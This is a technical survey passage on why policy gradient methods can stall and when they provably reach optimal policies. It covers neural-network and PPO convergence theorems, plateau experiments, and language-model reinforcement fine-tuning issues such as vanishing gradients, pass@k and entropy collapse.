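*Variance-Reduced Conservative Policy Iteration* (Agarwal, Bullins and Singh, 2022) shows that the gradient with respect to a model's parameters can be zero even when changing its output would improve the objective. The example uses a model much simpler than a network, $f_\theta(x)=\theta^2x$, and one data point, $x=1$, with a target of 1. The objective to maximise is $-(f_\theta(1)-1)^2/2$. Its derivative with respect to $\theta$ is $2\theta(1-\theta^2)$, which is zero at $\theta=0$. The model's output there is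 0, and the derivative with respect to the output is 1, so a higher output would be better. At $\theta=1$, the model fits the data point exactly.

The chain rule shows what went wrong. For a policy,

$$\nabla_\theta V=\Big(\frac{\partial\pi_\theta}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\pi V .$$

The left side can be zero because no small change to the policy would help, or because the matrix of derivatives cancels a change that would help. At $\theta=0$, it is zero for the second reason.

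This point is an unstable minimum of the objective, although Agarwal, Bullins and Singh call it a local optimum in parameter space. Started from $\theta=0.001$, gradient ascent reaches ½ in about 3 units of time. A ReLU, the function $\max(0,z)$ that many networks apply in each unit, can stop ascent completely. If the model is $\max(0,\theta)\,x$, every negative $\theta$ gives an output and a derivative of 0, so ascent from $\theta=-1$ never moves.

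A policy $\pi$ is locally optimal in *function* space, to accuracy $\varepsilon$, if

$$\max_{\pi'\in\Pi}\,\langle\nabla_\pi V^\pi,\ \pi'-\pi\rangle\le\varepsilon ,$$

where $\Pi$ is the policy class. For smooth parameterisations this implies a small gradient in the parameters, but the converse fails, as the example shows. Function-space optimality is also the more useful property. If training starts cover the states that matter, only a lack of closure under policy improvement can leave such a policy far from the best of all. In the two-state trap the parameter is itself a probability, so always-left is locally optimal in both senses and the lack of closure accounts for the loss. A neural network can have both problems at once.

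Conservative policy iteration, which Kakade and Langford introduced in 2002, searches directly in function space. Each round finds the policy in the class with the highest average advantage over the current policy and mixes a little of it into the current one. The parameterisation doesn't matter, so the method works even with decision trees. But its guarantee assumes a subroutine that can find the highest-advantage policy, which for a neural network is itself a non-concave training problem.

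### Very wide networks

The first global guarantees for neural policies, in 2019, rely on width. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Policy Gradient Methods*, use a softmax policy whose scores come from one hidden layer of $m$ ReLU units:

$$f(x;W)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^m b_r\max(0,\,W_r\cdot x).$$

The unit vector $x$ encodes the state and action. Each $b_r$ is set randomly to +1 or −1 and never changes. Training adjusts only the input weights $W_r$, which start at random with length around 1, and keeps the full weight vector within a distance $R$ of its initial value.

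In a wide network, this limit keeps each unit's weights almost where they began. If all units move the same distance, each moves by $R/\sqrt m$, which is 0.01 for $R=10$ and a million units. The output can still change by up to $R$, because $m$ units each contribute up to $R/\sqrt m$ times $1/\sqrt m$. But a unit switches on or off only if $W_r\cdot x$ was already very close to zero, which is true of few units. The pattern of active units determines the network's features, so the features barely change, and the policy stays close to a log-linear policy with a huge number of random features.

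For the natural gradient, Wang and colleagues multiply the scores by a factor that grows at every step, so the policy can become close to deterministic even though its weights hardly move. The best of the first $T$ policies then comes within order $\log n_A/((1-\gamma)\sqrt T)$ of the optimum, with values rescaled to the size of a single reward. The theorem requires a width of order $R^{10}T^6$. It also assumes that a network of this kind can represent every policy's action values, and that the optimal policy's visit frequencies are never too large relative to the current policy's.

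At that rate, reaching a target accuracy of 0.1 with ten actions and $\gamma=0.99$ takes about 5 million updates. The width is then around $10^{40}$, even if we set $R$ and the hidden constants to 1.

For the ordinary gradient, they prove only that it converges to a stationary point, with a width of order $R^{18}T^8$. That point is nearly optimal if weights within the radius $R$ can represent a function built from the ratio of the optimal policy's visits to the current policy's. They call this a mild regularity condition, but I disagree. In a two-action bandit where the policy picks the better action with probability 0.001, the ratio minus one is 999 at that action. The features have length at most 1, so $R$ must be about 500, which makes $R^{18}$ alone about $4\times10^{48}$. The same small probability also slows down the tabular softmax.

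*Neural Proximal/Trust Region Policy Optimization Attains Globally Optimal Policy* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2019) proves a similar rate for a version of PPO that penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the previous policy. The ideal new scores are the old scores plus a multiple of the estimated action values, as in mirror descent. In each round, the algorithm trains a network to fit these scores by regression, starting from the same random weights. The regression samples actions from the initial uniform policy, so actions that the current policy now rarely takes still affect the fit.

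After $K$ rounds the gap is of order $1/\sqrt K$. The policy network needs a width of order $K^6$, while the action-value network needs only order $K^2$, because the algorithm divides the policy network's output by a falling temperature, which amplifies its errors. Both widths also grow with the ratios between the optimal policy's visit frequencies and the current policy's.

A network that stays this close to its starting point can't learn new features. These theorems therefore extend the log-linear results to a very rich set of random features, but they don't explain what a network gains by learning its own.

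### Networks as distributions over neurons

Dividing the sum by the number of units $N$, instead of its square root, makes each unit's contribution much smaller. The units then have to move a distance that doesn't shrink with width before the output changes noticeably, so the features do change during training. Agazzi and Lu (2020) analyse this "mean-field" regime in *Global optimality of softmax policy gradient with single hidden layer neural networks*, for exact gradients, infinitely small steps and an entropy bonus with temperature $\tau$. As $N$ grows, the collection of units approaches a probability distribution over unit parameters, and training moves probability mass continuously through parameter space.

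Their main theorem is that *if* the distribution converges, the limiting policy is optimal for the regularised problem. A bandit shows why. Each unit is an output weight times a feature $\phi$. At a stationary distribution that covers all the features, the derivative with respect to the output weight must vanish for every one of them:

$$\int\phi(a)\,\big(r(a)-\tau\log\pi(a)-V\big)\,\pi(a)\,da=0 .$$

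Here $V$ is the regularised value. If combinations of the features can approximate any function, the bracket must be zero for every action, so $\pi(a)$ is proportional to $e^{r(a)/\tau}$, which is the regularised optimum. The model $\theta^2x$ gets stuck because its only derivative vanishes, but some unit can always improve the policy in a population that covers every feature.

The distribution of neurons must keep covering the parameter space. A continuous flow can't open a gap in this coverage in finite time, but a gap could still appear in the limit. Agazzi and Lu rule this out by showing that some output weights would keep growing near a suboptimal stationary point, which would move the distribution away from that point.

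The assumption about features is reasonable for common networks, but the theorem doesn't prove that training converges and gives no convergence rate. At any fixed time, a wide enough finite network follows the ideal flow closely, but the required width is unspecified and might grow with time. In two small experiments with 800 units, one of them with 100 states and 100 actions, the error fell steadily in every run, at rates that varied with the random start.

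### Assuming a well-conditioned Fisher matrix

Another approach allows any smooth parameterisation but makes two assumptions about every policy reached during training (Yuan, Gower and Lazaric, 2022; Fatkhullin, Barakat, Kireeva and He, 2023). The first is that the smallest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix never falls below some $\mu_F>0$. The second is an upper bound on the *transfer error* $\epsilon_{\text{bias}}$. The natural gradient fits a regression to the advantages on state-action pairs that the current policy visits, and the transfer error is that regression's mean squared error on the pairs that the optimal policy visits.

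The proof is short. By the performance difference lemma, $(1-\gamma)(J^*-J)$ is the average advantage over the optimal policy's visits. Split each advantage into its fitted value and an error. The errors contribute at most $\sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{bias}}}$. If the vectors $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ have length at most $G$, the fitted values contribute at most $G\|w\|$, where $w=(1-\gamma)F^{-1}\nabla J$ are the regression weights. Hence

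$$J^*-J(\theta)\le\frac{G}{\mu_F}\,\|\nabla J(\theta)\|+\frac{\sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{bias}}}}{1-\gamma}.$$

This is the weak gradient domination that the sample bounds assume, with $\chi=G/\mu_F$ and $\psi=\sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{bias}}}/(1-\gamma)$. The network's features can change as long as both assumptions hold throughout.

The first assumption does not hold for a softmax policy. In Wang and colleagues' formula, the Fisher matrix is, up to a factor, the covariance of the features under the policy's choice of action. If the features stay bounded, this covariance tends to zero as the policy becomes deterministic. For example, in a two-action bandit whose only parameter is the difference between the actions' scores, the matrix is the number $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of one action. It is 0.25 at $p=½$ and 0.0099 at $p=0.99$. When the best policy is deterministic, a successful run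 must therefore eventually violate the assumption for any $\mu_F > 0$.

If we stop at a gap of $\epsilon$, then $\mu_F$ is still about $\epsilon$ and $\chi$ is about $1/\epsilon$, so a sample bound proportional to $\chi^3/\epsilon^2$ grows like $\epsilon^{-5}$.

Common architectures violate the assumption even before training starts. Doubling a ReLU unit's input weights and halving its output weight leaves the network's function unchanged, so if both layers are trainable, the Fisher matrix has a zero eigenvalue at every parameter setting. In a finite problem, it also has a zero eigenvalue whenever the network has more than $n_S(n_A-1)$ parameters. The proof can use the smallest *non-zero* eigenvalue instead, since the gradient has no component in the redundant directions, but this eigenvalue also tends to zero as a softmax policy becomes deterministic.

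The assumption is more plausible for continuous actions drawn from a normal distribution with fixed variance around the network's output. The policy then stays random throughout training, so no factor in the Fisher matrix vanishes.

Measuring the transfer error requires samples from the optimal policy. Sherman and colleagues contrast it with the approximation error, which compares each update with the ideal update over all policies. An error computed from the agent's own data can't substitute for the transfer error. In the two-state trap with $\gamma=0.8$, suppose the policy goes right with probability 0.001 in both states. The fit has a mean squared error of about 0.0007 over the policy's own visits, because the large errors are on the action it almost never takes. The error is 6.7 over the optimal policy's visits. The last term of the bound is then about 13, although no policy in this example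 has a cost above 10.

### Clipped updates

In practice, PPO usually uses clipping. It collects a batch of data with the current policy and takes many gradient steps on that batch, weighting each action by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Once the ratio moves too far from 1 in the direction the advantage favours, that action stops contributing to the gradient.

Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, treat this as gradient ascent with a growing error. The first step on each batch follows the true gradient. Later steps follow a substitute, whose error is at most a constant times the distance that the parameters have moved since the batch began. With exact gradients, $C$ batches, $K$ steps per batch and a small enough step size $\eta$, they prove

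$$\min\|\nabla J\|^2\le\frac{2\Delta_0}{\eta\,C K}+\frac{\eta^2K^2B^2}{3},$$

where $\Delta_0$ is the initial gap and $B$ combines several constants. Extra steps on the same data shrink the first term and enlarge the second, so they help most when the step size is too small.

A second theorem covers sampled data in reshuffled minibatches, as in real implementations. Its bound adds errors from the finite batch and from the advantage estimates, and these remain however many batches the agent collects. In the theorem's simplified form, narrower clipping makes the bound worse because clipping discards part of the gradient. The theorem therefore shows that clipping needn't prevent convergence, but not how clipping helps.

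Both theorems bound only the gradient, which can be tiny even when the policy is very poor. Döring and colleagues cite one earlier PPO proof that obtains gradient domination for policies whose action probabilities stay above a fixed positive minimum, but that proof doesn't cover reusing reshuffled data.

Other recent results have similar limits. *Sample-Efficient Model Predictive Control via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) proves convergence to a stationary point for a clipped objective. The result applies when actions are drawn from normal distributions with fixed covariance and the update maximises the clipped objective at every round. *Towards Better Training Signal* (2026) has a convergence theorem for policy mirror descent with a different kind of clipping, which scales down a state's advantages when they are too large and leaves the probability ratios unchanged.

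### Any architecture, if every round succeeds

None of these theorems guarantees a near-optimal policy for a transformer, the architecture of current language models, when reward training adjusts all its layers. Even Döring and colleagues' result about gradients assumes a single bound on $\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\|$ for all parameter settings. An ordinary network with two trainable layers has no such bound, because the derivative with respect to one layer grows with the weights of the other.

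Huang and colleagues come closest, with a result that doesn't mention the architecture. They treat a complete response to a prompt as a single action. In each round, the target is the policy that an exact mirror descent step of size $\eta$ would produce, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the distance. If training lands close enough to the target in every round, the gap after $T$ rounds is at most

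$$\frac{\log(2\,\mathcal C_{\text{base}})}{\eta T}.$$

$\mathcal C_{\text{base}}$ is the average number of responses we would have to draw from the original model to see an optimal one. For $\mathcal C_{\text{base}}=6$ and $\eta=1$, reaching a target gap of 0.1 takes 25 rounds. "Close enough" then means a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about one millionth from each round's target.

Their version with clipping, PPO-Lite, keeps a penalty for moving away from the latest policy. The penalty determines the target, and clipping limits how much a few very large probability ratios can distort the estimate from a finite batch. The analysis by Döring and colleagues doesn't capture this benefit. The clipping interval must be wide enough not to change the target. With rewards between −1 and 1 and $\eta=1$, it allows ratios from 0.14 to 7.4, compared with the usual 0.8 to 1.2. Lowering the upper limit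 to 1.2 would require a penalty eleven times as strong and eleven times as many rounds.

The number of samples grows with the logarithm of the number of policies in the class. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters can represent at most $2^{16\text{ billion}}$ policies, so that logarithm is about $10^{10}$. With the numbers above, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the bound is about $7\times10^{13}$ responses. That is far too many to be practical, but the bound is polynomial in every quantity it depends on. The wide-network theorems have polynomial bounds only because they assume an enormous network.

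The theorem also assumes that the network can represent every target and that training in each round nearly maximises the clipped objective over the whole class. For a neural network, the second assumption leaves most of the problem from the start of this section unsolved, since the parameters can be stationary while the policy could still improve. Huang and colleagues leave the optimisation problem open when clipping is active, partly because the clipped objective isn't smooth. Their proof that gradient steps solve each round covers only log-linear policies on frozen features, with rewards exactly linear in those features. The same restriction applies to their guarantees for the squared-error methods behind the Kimi language models.

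## Experiments with neural networks and language models

When the optimal value is unknown, a reward curve that stops rising may reflect a local optimum, a flat region, gradient estimates too noisy for the step size, or the limits of the network. An experimenter can distinguish these causes by changing one thing at a time. Exact gradients remove the noise, a longer run tests for a flat region, and training the same network to imitate better behaviour shows whether it can represent a better policy.

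### Exact gradients on a small grid

In *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018) used exact gradients to remove estimation noise. Their agent starts in the top left corner of a 5×5 grid, and two other corners give rewards, one larger than the other. The policy is a tabular softmax, so the policy class is complete. From random starting parameters, gradient ascent still ended at the smaller reward about 25% of the time.

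To examine the surface around such a policy, they picked many random directions $d$ of length 1 and evaluated the objective a small distance $\alpha$ away on either side. If $\Delta^+$ and $\Delta^-$ are the two changes in the objective, then

$$\Delta^+-\Delta^-\approx 2\alpha\,\nabla V\cdot d,\qquad \Delta^++\Delta^-\approx\alpha^2\,d^\top H d,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The difference gives the slope along $d$ and the sum gives the curvature. Near the suboptimal policy the slopes were negligible and the curvatures all slightly negative, which looks like a local maximum.

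These runs had stalled on a plateau that leads towards a bad deterministic policy, not at a suboptimal stationary point. A softmax policy with finite scores reaches every square of the grid, so the earlier argument rules out such points. The runs might have escaped after a very long time. The convergence theorem for the tabular softmax doesn't settle whether they would have, because it assumes that training can start in every state.

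The value fell into a deep valley along the straight line in parameter space from the bad policy to a good one. *Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that any two policies can be joined by a path on which the value never drops below that of the worse one. It constructs this path from the straight line between their visitation distributions, which is also used in the hidden convexity argument. The grid therefore has a route from the bad policy to the good one without a valley, but the gradient at its start is almost zero.

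None of the runs ended at the smaller reward when the objective included an entropy bonus that shrank during training. Since the gradients were exact, the bonus must have helped by changing the shape of the objective, as in the proofs of Mei and colleagues.

The evidence from larger tasks is less clear. Ahmed and colleagues also trained simulated robots with REINFORCE, drawing actions from a normal distribution with a fixed standard deviation $\sigma$. On Hopper and Walker2d, policies trained with a larger $\sigma$ reached final rewards 2 to 8 times as high as those trained with $\sigma=0.1$. The best learning rate was ten times larger at $\sigma=1$ than at $\sigma=0.1$. On HalfCheetah, the final rewards were about the same for every $\sigma$. Since the gradients were estimated from samples, better exploration may explain part of the gain on Hopper and Walker2d.

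Random directions also become less informative as networks grow. With a billion parameters, a typical random direction of length 1 has a component of about 0.00003 along the gradient, so every sampled direction could lower the reward even when moving along the gradient would raise it.

### Plots of reward surfaces

For larger tasks, the reward surface has to be estimated from samples. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid with PPO and TRPO. They compared gradient estimates from about 2,000 state-action pairs, the usual number, with a reference gradient from ten million. The two correlated poorly and sometimes not at all, although the agents kept improving. The reward surface looked jagged when they estimated it from a few trajectories and fairly smooth when they used many, so a jagged plot may only reflect too few samples.

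*Cliff Diving* (Sullivan, Terry and colleagues, 2022) plotted the reward surfaces around PPO policies for 27 standard tasks. The surfaces had broad peaks for easy control problems but were mostly flat or spiky for Atari games with rare rewards. For one of these games, Montezuma's Revenge, the standard error averaged 65% of the mean reward, so noise could account for many of the spikes.

Sullivan and colleagues also found "cliffs", where the reward holds steady or rises for a short distance along the gradient and then drops sharply. To test whether cliffs matter, they trained briefly from 12 checkpoints at cliffs and 12 elsewhere, using PPO and A2C, an older method without clipping. Under one of the eight settings they tried, A2C lost 7.0% of its reward at the cliffs and gained 4.4% elsewhere, while PPO lost 0.2% at the cliffs and 0.1% elsewhere. They conclude that PPO avoids cliffs, which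 would explain its popularity. But PPO's average change never exceeded 0.4% under any setting, at cliffs or elsewhere, so it may have avoided the drops because it barely changed the policy.

The objective itself can be rough, in which case taking more samples won't smooth it. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, study systems in which small disturbances grow faster than the discount factor shrinks their effect. The objective may then have no gradient. In a variant of their example, the state doubles at every step until it reaches 1, the cost of each step equals the current state, and $\gamma=0.9$. The total discounted cost is 0 if the state starts at 0, but about 1.4 if it starts at one millionth, because it then reaches 1 within twenty steps. A tiny change in a policy's parameters can change the total cost just as sharply, and proofs that derive the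 step size from a smoothness constant don't cover such problems.

The landscape around a trained policy also depends on the algorithm that found it. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) measures how large a random change to the parameters can be before half of 64 altered copies fail the task. Policies from evolution strategies, which learn by trying random changes to the parameters, tolerated changes 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as PPO policies did, depending on the definition of failure. A plot of the landscape around a PPO policy is therefore a poor guide to the rest of it.

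### Changing one thing at a plateau

*Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues, 2026) has the most convincing diagnosis of a plateau. PPO keeps each new policy close to a recent reference policy, and Beukman and colleagues varied how strictly it does so. On a walking task with 512 simulated bodies, loosely constrained runs stopped improving early, even though their gradients and policy changes stayed large. When the constraint was tightened from a saved checkpoint, the same agent immediately resumed learning, and it caught up with runs that had used the tight constraint throughout. Loosening the constraint brought performance back down. So the network could evidently represent a better policy, and the agent wasn't trapped at the plateau.

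They obtained similar curves from gradient descent with noisy gradients on $x^\top x$ in 50 dimensions, a convex problem with no suboptimal stationary points. With step size $\eta$, the typical distance from the optimum settles at about $1.5\sqrt{\eta/(1-\eta)}$, which is 0.5 for $\eta=0.1$ and 0.15 for $\eta=0.01$. Running longer does not reduce it.

Using more data per update has the same effect as taking smaller steps. In Kinetix, a large collection of two-dimensional physics tasks, the standard configuration stopped improving before ten billion steps. With over a million simulations running in parallel, the reward kept rising for a trillion steps. All these tasks give frequent rewards, and Beukman and colleagues leave open whether the diagnosis applies when rewards are rare.

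Rewards are rare in MountainCar. The car receives 100 for reaching the top of a hill and a small penalty for using its engine, so a policy that does nothing scores higher than one that uses the engine but doesn't reach the top. In the *PC-PG* experiments, PPO learned to do nothing and never recovered. A better policy was available, since the policy-cover method solved the task from all five random seeds.

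Exploration isn't always enough. *Learning from Relative Action Credit for Escaping Local Minima* (2026) describes a robot arm that must pick up a peg and insert it. PPO learned to reach, grasp and lift the peg, but then earned no insertion reward for the rest of the run. A variant that also compares several actions sampled in the same situation left this plateau after about 650 iterations and reached about 95% of the maximum return. Giving ordinary PPO the same minimum amount of randomness didn't reliably help. Some of those runs left the plateau, but much later, which suggests a region of very slow progress rather than a true local optimum.

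Berseth (2025), in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, compares the policy's average return with that of the best 5% of the episodes it has generated. If the best episodes have much higher returns, the agent has found good behaviour but failed to learn it. Their returns were typically two to three times better on difficult tasks, but there was little difference on HalfCheetah. Adding a bonus for novelty raised returns but widened the gap between the best episodes and the average.

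This measure can exaggerate the problem when outcomes depend on luck. If an optimal policy earns 0 or 2 on a coin toss, its best 5% of episodes earn twice its average, even though the policy cannot be improved. This objection doesn't apply to Berseth's results for deterministic games. The agent could repeat its best episode exactly by replaying the same actions, but the trained policies still fell short of that episode.

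### A prompt as a state, a response as an action

Reinforcement learning of language models fits the theory in a simple form. The prompt is the state, the whole response is a single action, and the episode then ends. Pretraining, which teaches the model to predict text, sets the initial probability of every response. Unlike an agent in a maze, the model has no influence over which prompts come next, so training covers every state in the training set. (This isn't true of agents that use tools over many turns.)

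For language models, the difficulty lies instead in the number of possible actions, which are whole responses. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the units of text that the model produces, allows about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens. If a correct response requires 100 particular tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9, it produces that response about once in 38,000 attempts.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that the gradient for a prompt $x$ is small whenever the model's own responses earn nearly equal rewards:

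$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x)\|\;\le\;6\,L\,B_x\,\sigma_x^{2/3}.$$

Here $L$ is the length of the response, $B_x$ measures how strongly the parameters affect the token scores, and $\sigma_x$ is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's responses. The average reward doesn't appear, so the gradient is as small when almost all responses are equally bad as when almost all are equally good.

A case with two possible responses shows why. The correct response earns 1, the wrong one earns −1, and $p$ is the probability of the correct one. The derivative of the expected reward with respect to the difference between their scores is $2p(1-p)$, which is half the variance of the reward. At $p=0.001$ it is only 0.002. Supervised fine-tuning raises the log-probability of a given correct response, and its derivative is $1-p$, or 0.999. In a simplified linear model, Razin and colleagues prove that reinforcement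 learning takes at least on the order of $1/\sigma_x^2$ steps, compared with $\log(1/\sigma_x)$ for supervised training. The bound for reinforcement learning matches the slow start of softmax ascent in the two-action bandit.

When a model's outputs for a prompt all earn similar rewards, the expected policy gradient for that prompt is close to zero, even if the rewards are low. "Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models" looks for this effect in seven text-generation datasets, using the small models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the datasets had many prompts for which the pretrained model's outputs earned low rewards that barely varied. One of them, NarrativeQA, asks questions about a passage, and the pretrained model often continued the passage instead of answering. PPO tended to change a prompt's average reward more when the prompt's rewards had varied more before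 training, with a correlation of 0.48. For supervised training, the correlation was 0.05.

Poor exploration could produce the same pattern, so the researchers repeated the test with exact gradients. They first trained image and text classifiers to spread their probability over several random labels for each example. They then rewarded one correct label per example, which in some cases was not among the labels used in the first stage. Reinforcement learning failed to learn those examples in a reasonable time, while supervised training of the same networks learned them quickly. The exact gradients rule out sampling noise and the supervised result rules out the limits of the network, which leaves a flat region of the objective as the explanation.

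On NarrativeQA, PPO alone reached a training reward of 0.101, and PPO after supervised training reached 0.537. Higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures and entropy bonuses all gave lower training rewards than plain PPO. After a supervised phase with 40% of the steps and 1% of the labelled examples, PPO reached 96% of the reward it reached after full supervised training.

The bound also matters for the choice of reward model, a network that learns to score responses from human judgements. Ranking responses accurately is not enough to make a reward model good for training. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, and the language model picks the best one once in a million times and each of the others about half the time. A reward model that scores them 1, 0.01 and 0 ranks them correctly but barely distinguishes the two likely responses. Another that scores them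 0.9, 1 and 0 ranks the top two in the wrong order, but its initial gradient towards the second response is 100 times as large. Training with the less accurate reward model would therefore raise the true reward much faster, at least at first.

### Answers the base model never gives

When the only reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, training depends on the model sometimes answering correctly by chance. GRPO draws a group of responses to each prompt and scores each response against the group's average. If all the responses are wrong, every advantage is zero, and *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (2025) points out that the gradient from that prompt is zero too. With groups of eight and a success rate of 0.1%, all eight responses are wrong 99.2% of the time. The agent on the chain with one reward at the end has the same problem until it first reaches the end.

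*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, credits Davis and Recht with a general form of this result, that no algorithm in this family can make progress if the base model cannot produce any correct answers. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) also examines the base model's role in exploration. In the bound of Huang and colleagues, raising $\mathcal C_{\text{base}}$, the average number of draws per optimal response, from 6 to a million increases the number of rounds only from 25 to 145. However, at the higher value, it still takes about a million draws to see one optimal response to a prompt.

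A softmax gives every token a positive probability, so no response is outside the base model's distribution unless the sampling procedure cuts off unlikely tokens. The survey also reports a stronger argument, that reinforcement learning can only select among a model's existing abilities because it never introduces tokens outside this distribution. The conclusion doesn't follow, because learning depends on whether a response's probability is large enough to learn from.

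### The pass@k dispute

Researchers use pass@k to measure what a model can solve. It is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each answer is correct with probability $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. Yue and colleagues used it in 2025 to test whether reinforcement learning gives models new reasoning ability. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), they found that training often improved pass@1 but failed to improve pass@k at large $k$, and sometimes lowered it.

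Training can make a model far better for someone who asks once but worse for someone who can check hundreds of answers. Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.01%. Average pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from over 99% to 51%.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports the view that training mainly makes existing solutions more likely. The experiment used 29 school mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small open model, got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but got right after training. When sampled 64 times on each problem, the base model solved all 29 at least once. Its average success rate on a single attempt was already 23.5%, so these problems were far from the limit of its ability. The result shows that this training run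 made gains on problems the base model could already sometimes solve, but it doesn't rule out training going further.

Other work does claim that it can. ProRL, a study of longer training cited in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), claims in its title to expand "reasoning boundaries". The 2026 work on curricula, which control the order and difficulty of training problems, makes a similar claim. It attributes the usual failure to a missing gradient, because a model produces no correct answers to reinforce on problems just beyond its reach. A curriculum could help for the same reason that a policy cover helps on the chain, if success on easier problems makes correct answers to harder ones less rare.

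In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, longer training also improved accuracy after the reward seemed to have levelled off. The experimenters restarted training with a constant learning rate for 2,000 steps, and accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% under a lenient marking rule that ignores formatting. This is evidence of better reasoning, but not of solutions that the base model could never produce.

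Part of the dispute comes from treating failure in a limited number of samples as inability. If a model fails all 64 attempts at a problem, we can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 4.6%. A problem that becomes solvable after training may have had a success rate of 1% or one in a billion before it. For a softmax policy these cases differ only in degree, but training takes far longer from the lower rate. A rise from one in a billion to one half would be a new ability in practice, even if the solution always had nonzero probability. Correct final answers can also come from faulty reasoning or from test problems in the training data, so the solutions behind the curves need to be checked too.

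### Entropy collapse

Training on rewards makes successful responses more likely, and the model's choices usually become less varied. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) describes how entropy often falls early in training under PPO and GRPO and continues towards zero. In one run that trained a search agent in *What Broke & Why* (2026), entropy per token fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, and the agent stopped exploring.

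These small entropies add up over a response. If they are in natural-log units and hold on average for each token, a 100-token response has a total entropy of 18.8 at the start of training and 7 at the end. That is equivalent to choosing among about 150 million equally likely responses at the start and about 1,100 at the end.

If one response is best, a policy that converges to it must lose all its entropy, as in the softmax theorems, so falling entropy is not in itself a failure. It is a problem when the reward is still poor, because the better responses then become too rare to sample. This is the slow region near a bad corner, and it is harder to leave here because the agent no longer has the exact gradient.

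Researchers disagree about the main cause of the loss of variety. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) lists the clipping threshold, the number of updates on old data and the diversity of the training problems. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) adds the model's architecture and proposes its own explanation, that variance accumulates over a long run and degrades the distribution the model is trained towards. These explanations are compatible, since each factor could speed up the loss.

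The entropy bonus that worked on the small grid works poorly with a large vocabulary. *PAEC* (2026) explains that it can move probability to unlikely tokens that make no sense. Suppose a model gives 99% probability to one token. Putting the other 1% on a single sensible alternative gives an entropy of 0.056, while spreading it over 100,000 tokens gives 0.171, so the bonus is about three times as large when the alternatives are mostly nonsensical. If the model spread the 1% this way at each of 100 tokens, 37% of responses would contain no random token. In Razin and colleagues' NarrativeQA experiments, raising the bonus coefficient from 0.01 to 1 lowered the training reward from 0.080 to 0.011.

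Newer countermeasures are more selective. *PAEC* applies the bonus only at positions where the choice of token is likely to affect later reasoning. The entropy-flow work attributes the collapse to an imbalance between updates that raise entropy and updates that lower it. Its method for correcting the imbalance had the best results of the methods compared, in tests of two base models on six mathematics benchmarks. Better scores show that the method is useful, but they don't show that the model avoided a suboptimal policy, because the best achievable scores are unknown.

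### Agreement with the theorems

The experiments agree best with the theory of softmax policies. In the theorems, the time that gradient ascent needs depends on the probability of good actions, and Razin and colleagues found the same dependence in real networks with exact gradients. A decaying entropy bonus helped on the small grid, which also fits the theory, though the proofs of a linear rate assume that training starts in every state, and in the experiment it did not. The plateaus that Beukman and colleagues removed match the basic inequality for noisy ascent.

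A finite run can't test a theorem about convergence in the limit, because softmax gradient ascent that is still stuck after a million steps may converge later. The experiments also don't test the theorems for extremely wide networks or the bounds that contain the transfer error, since none of them measured that error.

Base-model coverage is easier to measure when a program can check the answers. If every correct answer counts as optimal, an average success rate of 23.5% on the 29 mathematics problems means that $\mathcal C_{\text{base}}$ is at least 4.3. With that minimum value and a step size of 1, the bound of Huang and colleagues gives 22 rounds to reach a gap of 0.1. But a rising reward curve doesn't show whether each round ended close enough to its target policy for the bound to apply.
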